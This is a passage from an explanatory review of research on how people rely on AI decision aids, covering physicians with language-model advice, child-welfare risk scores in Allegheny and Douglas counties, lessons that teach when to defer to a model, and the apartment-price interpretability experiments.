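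Experience may help less when a system misses something than when it gives a wrong answer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

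No study has directly compared the effects of medical experience and AI training, but there is good reason to expect experience to protect physicians more. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Their main difficulty is therefore probably recognising a wrong diagnosis, whoever suggests it. A course on language models can remind physicians to check an answer, but they need medical knowledge to see what is wrong with it. Sánchez notes that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

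### Adding confidence signals

The third trial tested a change to what physicians see on the screen, which a hospital can make even though it can't give them ten more years of experience. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 trained physicians into two groups. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

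One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two signals. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test), meant to give physicians a realistic idea of how often to trust it. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each case, with a coloured traffic light. The researchers averaged the judgements of three other language models from different families to get the rating.

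Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. Since everyone had trained and only some saw the signals, the trial shows that signals can add something to training. Because the trial included no untrained physicians, it is unclear whether they would gain as much from the signals. If they would, a hospital might get the same benefit without the course.

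The traffic light probably had more effect than the accuracy figure, because it could differ between a right recommendation and a wrong one. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, like a general warning. However, all the physicians in the second group saw both, so the trial can't separate their effects. General information about errors may also have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students diagnosed a fictional disease after learning either that an AI system was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The paper reports that warning people about errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

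It is also unclear whether the signals made physicians reject good advice. The registry listing *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* gives the planned main outcome as how often physicians uncritically accepted incorrect recommendations. The preprint's main result is instead an overall reasoning score. A higher score suggests that any new under-reliance did not cancel out the benefit, at least when half the recommendations were wrong. In practice, far fewer would be wrong, and needless doubt about correct advice would do more harm.

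The traffic light depends on other language models to detect errors in a recommendation. Errors that researchers plant may be easy for these models to detect, but a model's natural errors could be harder because models trained on similar texts may share them. If they do, a physician would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

A misleading signal of this kind can do great harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% when they answered questions alone to 82.6% when they then received a language model's advice. But a supporting citation made the advice more convincing whether or not the advice was correct. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one, while those who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the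 time with a citation and 92% without one. Before a hospital adds traffic lights, it should therefore check on its own cases how often they turn green for a wrong answer.

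## Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County and a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer fault showed wrong risk scores to the screeners who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. The screeners had learned almost nothing about how the score worked, yet they often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Researchers have since studied how they did this and whether beginners can learn to do the same.

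### What the score predicts

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the county handles a report. When someone such as a teacher or relative calls the hotline, a call screener notes the allegation, looks up public records on the family and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of facts from those records into a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends either opening an investigation (screening the report in) or not (screening it out), and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the score is 18 or higher, the tool marks the report as a mandatory screen-in. The supervisor can still override this but has to explain why in writing.

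Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) describes the score as the likelihood that a child will later enter foster care. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead calls it the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". These are different events, since some children suffer harm that nobody discovers and others enter foster care because officials misjudged the danger. If the model still predicts foster care, a screener who learned about it from the web page would start with the wrong idea of what the score means.

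A screener has to decide a different question, whether anyone should visit this family now. A child may be in danger tonight but never enter foster care. The county's own actions also affect whether the prediction comes true. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that an investigation was bound to raise the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children."

The county chose the two-year horizon so that screeners would consider long-term risk as well as immediate danger. Erin Dalton, the department's director, defends the tool by saying that nobody should have to make around 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information, according to a news digest from NCJA, an American criminal justice association.

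The county's website still describes the tool as in use. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center reports that families and their lawyers cannot see the scores. HRDAG (2023), a group of statisticians who examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that the ACLU and the federal Department of Justice were concerned about how it flagged parents with disabilities. By early April 2026, a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit from a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are all people, but NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of the tool, expects a trial to examine the algorithm too if the case does not settle.

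### Learning the model by guessing its score

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most had used the tool for years but knew very little about how it worked. They remembered a superficial lesson from years earlier on how to run it and read the score. Few could recall anyone telling them which facts the model used or how much each counted. The screen showed only a number or a message about mandatory screening.

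Screeners taught themselves about the tool by looking through a family's records, guessing the score and then running the tool, an informal version of forward simulation with immediate feedback. They also discussed surprising scores with colleagues. Some ran the tool twice on the same report, once with a particular relative and once without, to see how much that person's records changed the score. Kawakami and colleagues describe the screeners' guesses as often accurate but give no success rate. The researchers also compared the workers' beliefs about the tool with the county's published documentation.

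| What workers believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| More contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct. Records of substance abuse raised it slightly, but records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
| More people in the report raise the score | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
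| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely correct |
| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Incorrect. The broad type of allegation had counted since 2018, though the details had not |

The mistake about children shows a limit of learning from experience. Large families usually have more records than small ones, and some of those records raise the score. A screener who sees high scores for large families can easily conclude that having more children raises the score. To test this, she would have to change only the number of children, which she can rarely do with a real report.

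Other surprises were harder to learn from. One supervisor ran the tool several times on what seemed to be the same information and saw the score fall from 14 to 7. Experiences like this led some workers to see the tool as unreliable, and one compared using it to "religious faith."

Workers wanted to know which databases the model drew on, which facts it used and how much each counted. They also wanted to see which relatives had contributed to a score, and one wondered whether dead relatives could affect it. Several asked for a way to change a fact on the screen and see the result. Scores between about 10 and 14 frustrated them most, because the screen didn't show what had produced a middling number. Some were willing to consider a child's long-term risk but didn't know how to weigh it against the allegation in front of them. A list of the model's facts and weights would not help with that,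 because how to weigh the two is a matter of county policy rather than a property of the model.

More teaching would not have removed the pressure to agree with the score either. Workers knew that analysts met monthly to discuss how often workers overrode mandatory screen-ins, and some said they occasionally followed a high score against their own judgement. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers then watched this screener switch from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score, although it was below the mandatory level. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it." An employer who saw this as over-reliance and sent the screener on a course would probably be addressing the wrong problem.

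### Why the county held back the details

The county deliberately told its workers little about the model. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who knew more would manipulate the data they entered to get the score they wanted. The researchers accept that this is a real concern. For example, a screener chooses the type of allegation from a list, and that choice affects the score.

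However, workers who were kept uninformed still acted on their beliefs about the model. One worker, who thought the type of allegation affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering data in case this raised it unfairly. Workers could also learn a good deal by running the tool with and without a relative included, and the county had published much of the documentation online. Kawakami and colleagues therefore doubt that the policy achieved its purpose, and they report that it left workers distrustful and feeling unequipped to use the tool well.

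The county's fear is still partly justified, because a worker who knew the exact weights could manipulate a score more efficiently than one who was guessing. But the county could explain a score after the screener has saved the report, and keep a record of any later changes. That would give workers much of what they asked for while making manipulation easier to spot.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

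The computer fault occurred early in the tool's use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the tool's database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, so the model calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

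At that time, the tool used two models, one to predict foster care and the other to predict another call to the hotline. The screen showed the highest score from either model for any child in the report, and a foster-care score of 18 or more triggered the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county introduced the tool, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out reports that the county had to investigate anyway, such as those of sexual abuse, and reports on families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

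Screeners used the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards their choices matched the correct scores more closely. The figures for particular groups of reports show that they did not follow it blindly.

| Group of reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Before the tool, reports that would have been mandatory | 58% |
| With the tool, reports whose correct score made them mandatory | 71% |
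| With the tool, reports displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports displayed as mandatory only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | around 30% |

Screeners handled errors best when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated those with understated scores about twice as often as the rest. After visiting these families, caseworkers opened a case or provided services for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families with the same displayed scores. Caseworkers do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly, but they may have looked at the same family history as the screeners.

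Screeners guarded much less well against overstated scores. They still investigated 57% of the reports for which investigation was mandatory only because of an error. Below the top of the scale, they treated families with overstated scores much like families whose scores were correct. An overstated score can lead to a needless investigation of a family.

Screeners could resist some of these errors without knowing the model. The fault affected the facts used in the calculation, but the correct facts remained in the records that screeners read themselves. They had also heard the caller's account, which the model did not use. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to reach a decision from this material alone.

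Among reports whose correct score made investigation mandatory, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. A screener who decided from the call and the records would produce this pattern without judging the score or noticing that it was wrong. The result is therefore good evidence of independent checking but not of decision understanding.

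If the displayed number made so little difference to these high-risk reports, it can't easily explain why the share that screeners investigated rose from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived. Perhaps the tool led screeners to examine records more carefully in general, but nobody has tested this.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started work after the tool arrived would do as well. This matters more as the staff who started before it leave. By the time of the field study, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. The researchers were also unsure whether showing screeners the model's inputs would have helped. Screeners might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the original records.

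### Teaching beginners what the model cannot know

The model would still lack some information even if every database worked perfectly. In one case that Kawakami and colleagues describe, the score seemed high mainly because it included a child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the office overrode the score. In other cases, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other during a dispute. The model counts each report towards the family's risk, but a screener who has spoken to the parents can judge why they called.

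*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with the help of AI predictions. The practice was faster than real work, and their decisions affected no family. The reports included written accounts of each case, which the model could not use. With practice, the novices began to disagree with the model in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. They drew on the written accounts to explain when they would or would not rely on a prediction.

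The researchers call this skill critical use, meaning the ability to weigh a prediction against relevant information the model lacks. It differs from understanding the model's calculations, since a novice could learn that the model has no information about a visiting relative without learning how much weight it gives to an earlier report. Teaching workers what the model leaves out would also largely avoid the county's worry about manipulation, because that knowledge gives them few ways to change the score.

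Critical use of the risk score needs a different measure from the one that suited ChatGPT's answers to maths puzzles, which were simply right or wrong. A foster-care prediction eventually proves right or wrong too, but that does not show whether the screener made a good decision. In another real case, workers investigated a report despite a low score because the caller had described worrying details about a relative visiting the child. Suppose the investigation leads the relative to move out and the child never enters foster care. The low score would then count as correct and the override as a mistake, even though the screener had protected the child. Training people to agree with the model's target would therefore teach them to ignore warnings like the caller's.

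Comparing novices with experienced workers avoids this problem but creates another, since experienced workers can be wrong. In Allegheny County they had some false beliefs about the model, sometimes gave in to pressure and often failed to correct overstated scores. A novice who learned to disagree as they do would pick up their mistakes. The novices' explanations are also imperfect evidence of why they made their choices, as the screener who denied ever changing a recommendation shows. A stronger test would be to have a panel of senior social workers judge whether each report needed an investigation without seeing the scores.

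### Three hours of training in Colorado

Douglas County, Colorado, uses a similar tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). It is a useful comparison because caseworkers there took a mandatory three-hour course when the tool was introduced. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score. These teams were supposed to discuss each report first, then look at the score and consider it in their final decision.

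The course taught caseworkers that the score came from past records of child-welfare reports and public benefits, and that it did not oblige them to do anything. They also learned that it used nothing from the current report, which was the main information the model lacked. The course did not cover the technical details, and some caseworkers admitted they hadn't read the training materials. Several expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although this model did not use criminal records. Like the screeners in Allegheny County, they played guessing games with the scores and found those in the middle of the scale unhelpful; one caseworker called them "useless."

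Caseworkers accepted a score without question when it matched their own view. When it didn't, they usually explained it away, often by saying that the model relied too much on the past or lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, they reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, and accepted that they could not rule out abuse. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues already handling an earlier report about the same child.

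Some explanations were specific to the family, as when caseworkers thought a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. Other explanations would have applied to almost any family. The model never uses the current report, so a caseworker can always say that it has missed something. Knowing what a model leaves out can therefore improve judgement or become an excuse to ignore every unwelcome score. A course could address this by asking learners to name the missing fact and explain why it should change the risk, and by including cases in which the score ought to change their minds.

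No one knows whether the caseworkers in Colorado were wrong to dismiss the scores. Even a child with the highest score had only a 35% chance of entering foster care within two years. The study also had no untrained group, so it can't show what the three hours of training achieved.

It also doesn't prove that the scores had no influence. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. For a ten-point rise in the score, it is compatible with anything from about 60% lower odds of an investigation to about 80% higher odds. They also cite suggestive evidence from the wider randomised trial that caseworkers who could see the scores investigated slightly more of the high-risk reports.

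## Lessons built around one model's errors

The three-hour course in Douglas County taught caseworkers what information their model lacked. A course can also teach which cases a particular model tends to get wrong, so people know when to disregard its advice. Researchers have built these onboarding lessons in several ways, with results ranging from a clear gain in accuracy to a small loss.

### What pathologists wanted to know

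Cai, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limitations, and what its developers had designed it to do well. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. For instance, a pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to overrate borderline tumours can allow for that.

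For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about how to introduce an AI system to people without a technical background. Such interviews can guide what a lesson covers, but testing whether that content improves decisions requires an experiment.

A fact sheet is the simplest way to give people this information. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote one for a model that detects traffic lights in blurred road photographs. It listed the model's inputs and outputs, where its training photographs came from, and how often the model (78%) and people (72%) were right. It also said that the model was right on 83% of photographs with no cars, 90% of those with more than five traffic lights, and 62% of those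 with one to four.

Only some of those figures are easy to use. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains cars, but someone still deciding whether it contains a traffic light can't know that it contains three. A lesson on a model's weaknesses has to describe them using features the learner can recognise before she knows the answer.

### Learning a model's clues

A lesson can also teach the clues that the model itself uses. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried this in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* with 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the other half about imagined stays. A simple model that gives each word a fixed weight could tell them apart with 86% accuracy. One of its clues that a review was fake was the word "Chicago", because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

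The first experiment divided 480 American online workers into six groups:

- One group had no lesson.
- One group read six rules taken from scientific papers, for example that genuine reviews say more about the layout of a place.
- Three groups judged ten example reviews. After each one they saw the right answer, the model's answer and the ten words that mattered most to the model, in red for fake and green for genuine. The examples were a random selection, a selection that covered as many important words as possible, or a selection that repeated important words at intervals.
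- One group had both the rules and the repeating examples.

Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. After the lessons, people answered correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. All five taught groups did better than the untaught group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the rules and the random examples. The carefully chosen examples were no better than random ones. Of the people who had a lesson, 74% called it useful. The figure was 90% for the group given rules and examples together, although that group was not significantly more accurate than the other taught groups.

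In the second experiment, another 480 people all took the combined lesson, and the researchers varied the help on the screen. Accuracy was again about 60% without help, but about 70% when the model's clue words appeared in red and green on each new review. Adding the model's answer, the rules and a statement of the model's accuracy did not improve results significantly further. Lai and colleagues note that an earlier study had reached a similar best accuracy with almost no teaching, so the coloured words probably helped more than the lesson did.

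In the third experiment, everyone saw highlighted words, but only some people got a lesson. The lesson helped, but it explained only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy, while the source of the highlights explained 13%. People did best with highlights from the simple model, even though the other model, a neural network called BERT, was right more often (91% of the time).

These lessons taught people how to spot a fake review but did little to teach them when to doubt the model. The model had classified all ten example reviews correctly, so learners never saw it make a mistake. That may be one reason so few people outperformed it. Of the 320 people who had coloured highlights in the second experiment, 26 scored higher than the model on their 20 reviews.

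### Finding where people rely on the wrong answer

Mozannar's group has concentrated on teaching people when to doubt a model. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes an early version of their lesson, in which learners worked through nine examples. For each, they either answered themselves or deferred to the AI. They then saw the true answer, the AI's answer and two similar cases, and wrote a sentence to remind themselves when to defer. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they knew exactly where it failed. Only half of the learners described those weaknesses correctly. Those who did were significantly more accurate afterwards, though they may have been more able to begin with.

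Mozannar and colleagues therefore had a program write the descriptions in their 2023 method, which has five steps.

1. **Record people's habits.** People judge a set of cases alone and then with the model's help, but without a lesson. The researchers note when they use the model's answer. For the traffic lights, 25 people provided this information.
2. **Find groups of cases.** A program turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for a neighbourhood in which people would make fewer mistakes if they always used the model's answer, or always ignored it. It keeps a group only if the group is neither too small nor too large, the same advice suits most of its cases, and following that advice would prevent enough mistakes.
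3. **Describe each group.** A language model reads short captions of 15 cases from inside the group and five from outside, and writes a description. The program looks for the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises its text. The first description of a group of empty highways at night did not mention the lack of cars, because the captions listed only what was in each photograph. A busy city street, which also fitted the description, exposed the gap.
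4. **Teach.** Each group becomes a short lesson. The learner judges one example with the model's answer on the screen and finds out whether she and the model were right. She then reads the description, the advice to use or ignore the model, and how accurate people and the model are in that group. Afterwards she repeats any lesson whose example she got wrong.
5. **Test.** The learner judges new cases.

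The second step is to find where people rely on the model too much or too little, which isn't always where the model makes mistakes. People don't need a lesson about a model error they already catch, but they may need one about cases that the model handles well and they don't.

Suppose the loan officer from the earlier examples receives 100 applications, 20 from self-employed people and 80 from salaried ones. Before the lesson, she accepts the system's advice for half of each group, without being able to tell which advice is right, and decides the rest herself.

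| Invented example, correct decisions | 20 self-employed | 80 salaried | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Loan officer alone | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Together, before the lesson | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| She ignores the system for the self-employed and uses it for the salaried | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| She ignores it for the self-employed and also becomes warier about the salaried, accepting a quarter of the advice | 10 | 54 | 64 |

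The lesson raises her correct decisions from 68 to 82, more than she or the system could reach alone. Twelve of the 14 additional correct decisions come from the salaried applicants, for whom she should have relied on the system more. A lesson that covered only the system's weakness would add two. If it also made her suspicious of the system in general, as in the last row, she would make fewer correct decisions than before the lesson.

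The same sum shows which groups are worth teaching. Suppose a group has n cases. The system is right in a fraction a of them, she is right in a fraction q when she decides alone, and she currently accepts the advice in a fraction s. If she always accepted the advice, she would make n(1 − s)(a − q) more correct decisions, and if she always ignored it, she would make ns(q − a) more. A group is therefore worth a lesson only if it is fairly large, her accuracy differs clearly from the system's, and she doesn't already accept or ignore the advice as she should.

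### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on the traffic-light photographs, with 50 people in each condition, and on multiple-choice exam questions answered by the language model GPT-3.5. Everyone saw the fact sheet, so the experiment measured what the lessons added to it. Some people also saw live recommendations, which repeated the advice on the screen whenever a new case belonged to one of the groups.

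| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After the lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| After practice and feedback without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

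For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 9 points based on the published standard errors. People who took the lessons also did better with the model than either did alone, an uncommon result known as complementary performance. They chose the model's answer more often than people without lessons (26% of the time versus 17%) and decided faster. Learning about a model's errors therefore doesn't necessarily make people rely on it less.

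It is less certain that the described groups produced the gain. People who practised on examples with feedback but never saw a description reached 80.4%, though their examples came from a different method of finding errors. The researchers note that these people did not do significantly better than people without lessons. But they also did not do significantly worse than people who received the full lessons. The difference was 2.2 points, with an interval from about −1.5 to 6, so ordinary practice with feedback might provide much of the benefit.

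The program also may not find a model's true weaknesses. In a separate test, Mozannar and colleagues simulated a model and people with known strengths and weaknesses, then checked whether the program could recover them. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for road photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. Competing methods did about as badly. A group can still be useful if its boundaries are wrong, but learners shouldn't rely on its description to tell them where the model fails.

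On the exam questions, the lessons had no detectable effect, although the interval (about −5 to 4 points) does not rule out a modest effect in either direction. People alone were 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, so there were probably few groups of questions on which they should have ignored it. The model also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. These explanations sometimes included a reason for doubt, such as the question not specifying which president was meant, so readers had a warning about those particular answers even without a lesson.

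The live recommendations showed no sign of helping. On the exam questions, people who saw them without having had the lessons scored five points lower than people who had neither, and took six seconds longer per question, though the drop in score was at most weakly significant. With traffic lights, people who had both lessons and recommendations chose the model's answer 67% of the time and were no more accurate than people who had only the lessons. People may find it easy to follow a rule on the screen even when it doesn't fit the case.

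### Practising on mistakes

A simpler kind of lesson lets people experience a system's mistakes without sorting the mistakes into groups. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, though still not completely. Checking more is useful when the evidence is available, because a person who checks can accept correct advice as well as reject wrong advice.

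In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) used mistakes to correct people's judgment of their own performance. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions with AI advice. Those who overestimated how well they did relied on the AI too little. The tutorial gave people the correct answers, explained why their wrong choices were wrong, and showed them that the AI could be wrong too.

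After the tutorial, people judged their own performance much more accurately, but overall they did not rely on the AI significantly more appropriately or give significantly more correct answers. Those who had overestimated themselves began to rely on the AI more appropriately, while those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and answered less accurately. He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators felt superior to the AI once they discovered how good they were.

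Chance could also produce part of this pattern. Someone who was unlucky on the early questions would look like an overestimator and would probably do better on the next ones even without a tutorial. The reverse is true of someone who was lucky.

The same laboratory's later debugging exercise, the hotel-review practice described earlier, had worse results. In that study, He and colleagues compared results from before and after the exercise for the 177 people who did it.

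| Debugging exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the exercise, people also became slightly worse at keeping their own right answers, whereas greater scepticism alone should have made them better at it. Only the fall in accuracy was clearly significant across the whole group. The AI was right in 80% of the test cases, so rejecting more of its advice was bound to lower their accuracy.

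The researchers suspect that early mistakes led people to underrate the AI. They had not told participants that it was more accurate than the practice suggested. In the group that saw the AI's worst answers first, the share of disagreements in which people switched to its answer fell from 39% to 29%. However, the figures in He and colleagues' expanded paper support this explanation only weakly. Before the exercise, people already thought the AI was right in about six of ten cases, and their average estimate hardly changed afterwards. It fell noticeably only in the group that saw the worst answers first, from 6.0 to 5.6.

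The exercise may not have caused the whole decline. A control group judged the same eight reviews without corrections or feedback, and the changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30, so some people may have been tired. The highlights also came from BERT, and in the experiments by Lai and colleagues, seeing the words important to BERT had helped people less than seeing the words important to the simple model.

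Even so, a teacher can easily avoid the risk by telling learners the system's real accuracy and explaining that practice sets contain more errors than real work does, because learners would otherwise rarely see one. The fact sheet in the traffic-light lessons gave the system's real accuracy, and the lessons also showed people their own accuracy and the model's in each group. The dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) concludes that misjudging the AI's competence can cause over-reliance and misjudging one's own can cause under-reliance. People therefore need to learn about their own competence as well as the model's.

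### Knowing where without knowing why

Someone who has learned to ignore a model on empty highways at night only partly understands its decisions, because she knows where it fails but not how it reaches its answers. None of these experiments asked people to predict the model's output for new cases, so it is uncertain whether they learned even where it fails. The results show whether people made better decisions, which is what an employer cares about most, but a person can make better decisions by following a rule she doesn't understand.

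Learners often notice that the lessons don't explain the model's reasons. Before their main experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering students take the lessons. All 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake review, and seven resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". Another asked for the exact reason the model treated a word as deceptive.

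"Chicago" plausibly counts because people who invent reviews tend to be vague, and telling students this would have helped. They could have applied the same idea to words that never appeared in the lesson, which they couldn't do by memorising "Chicago" alone. Knowing the connections helped people in the starship experiments in the same way.

But often nobody knows why a model fails where it does. The program that finds groups of traffic-light photographs can identify a group where people should rely on the model more, or less, but not what inside the network causes this. To teach the reason, researchers would first have to extract it from the model, as they have tried to do with AlphaZero for chess grandmasters. For routine work on familiar cases, a rule about where the model fails may be enough.

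### When the model or the cases change

A rule without a reason is most likely to mislead people when conditions change. All the hotels in the review experiments were in Chicago. Lai and colleagues point out that a mention of Chicago in a review of a New York hotel could be a specific comparison, a sign of real experience. The model would misjudge that review by applying its old clue, and so would a student who had memorised the clue.

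An update to the model can do as much damage, even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose the bank retrains its system. It now judges 16 of the 20 self-employed applicants correctly instead of 6, and 66 of the 80 salaried ones instead of 72. Its overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82%. The loan officer still ignores it for the self-employed, where she gets 10 right, and follows it for the salaried, where she now gets 66 right. Her total falls from 82 to 76. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make a model more accurate but the team of person and model less accurate.

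People may not notice that their knowledge of a model is out of date. The workers in Allegheny County who thought the current allegation didn't count may have been remembering an older version of the model. An employer who teaches a model's weaknesses should therefore find out when the supplier changes the model, and retest the rules before people go on using them.

Automation makes this easier. Once an employer has a set of cases with known answers and a record of how people judge them without the model, it can run the new model on the same cases and repeat the search for groups. It would still need to check people's current habits, since the old lesson will have changed them. Known answers are also easy to get for traffic lights but harder to get for loans that take years to fail.

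Language models make the problem more pressing, because their suppliers replace them often and people use them for many different tasks. The exam-question results come from GPT-3.5, an older model, so a list of its weak subjects would be of little use to someone working with a current one.

Signals that come with each answer don't go out of date in the same way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But the physicians in the citation experiment were much worse at rejecting wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation. A source can expose an error if the reader compares it with the answer, but a reader who only sees that a source exists may trust the answer more. A course could teach people to check whether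 a source supports an answer, and that skill would still be useful after the model is updated.

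## A model simple enough to follow: the apartment-price experiments

Often nobody can teach why a model fails, because nobody knows. A designer can avoid this problem by using an interpretable model, whose whole calculation fits on a screen. People who can see the calculation might not need a course, because they could work out the model's output themselves, follow it when it made sense and correct it when it didn't. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do each of these things, in four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States.

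### Working out a price by hand

Suppose a model predicts apartment prices in an imaginary town with this invented formula:

price = $200,000 × bathrooms + $500 × square feet − $50,000

Suppose an apartment has two bathrooms and 900 square feet. The model adds $400,000 for the bathrooms and $450,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $50,000, which gives a predicted price of $800,000. Doing this sum by hand is a forward simulation, and it gives the model's exact prediction. We can also find a weakness in the formula without any sales data. If the owner turns a bedroom into a third bathroom, the prediction rises to $1 million, although most buyers would probably pay less than before.

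The simpler of the two formulas in the experiments had the same form. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues fitted it to apartment sales on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015.

### What the formula changed

The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. Each of the other four had a model that used either two or eight facts about an apartment, with its formula either visible or hidden. Everyone could see all eight facts, including the number of bedrooms, whether or not the model used them. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions were the same for all but one of the test apartments. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from how the screen presented the model.

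Participants practised on ten apartments and saw the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the selling price. The last two apartments had unusual layouts. One, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact formula put it at $1.19 million. The other, which the researchers had made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula put it at about $1.5 million.

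People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw the eight-fact formula guessed them worst, behind even people who saw no formula. Seeing the calculation is therefore not much use for forward simulation if it is too long to do in your head.

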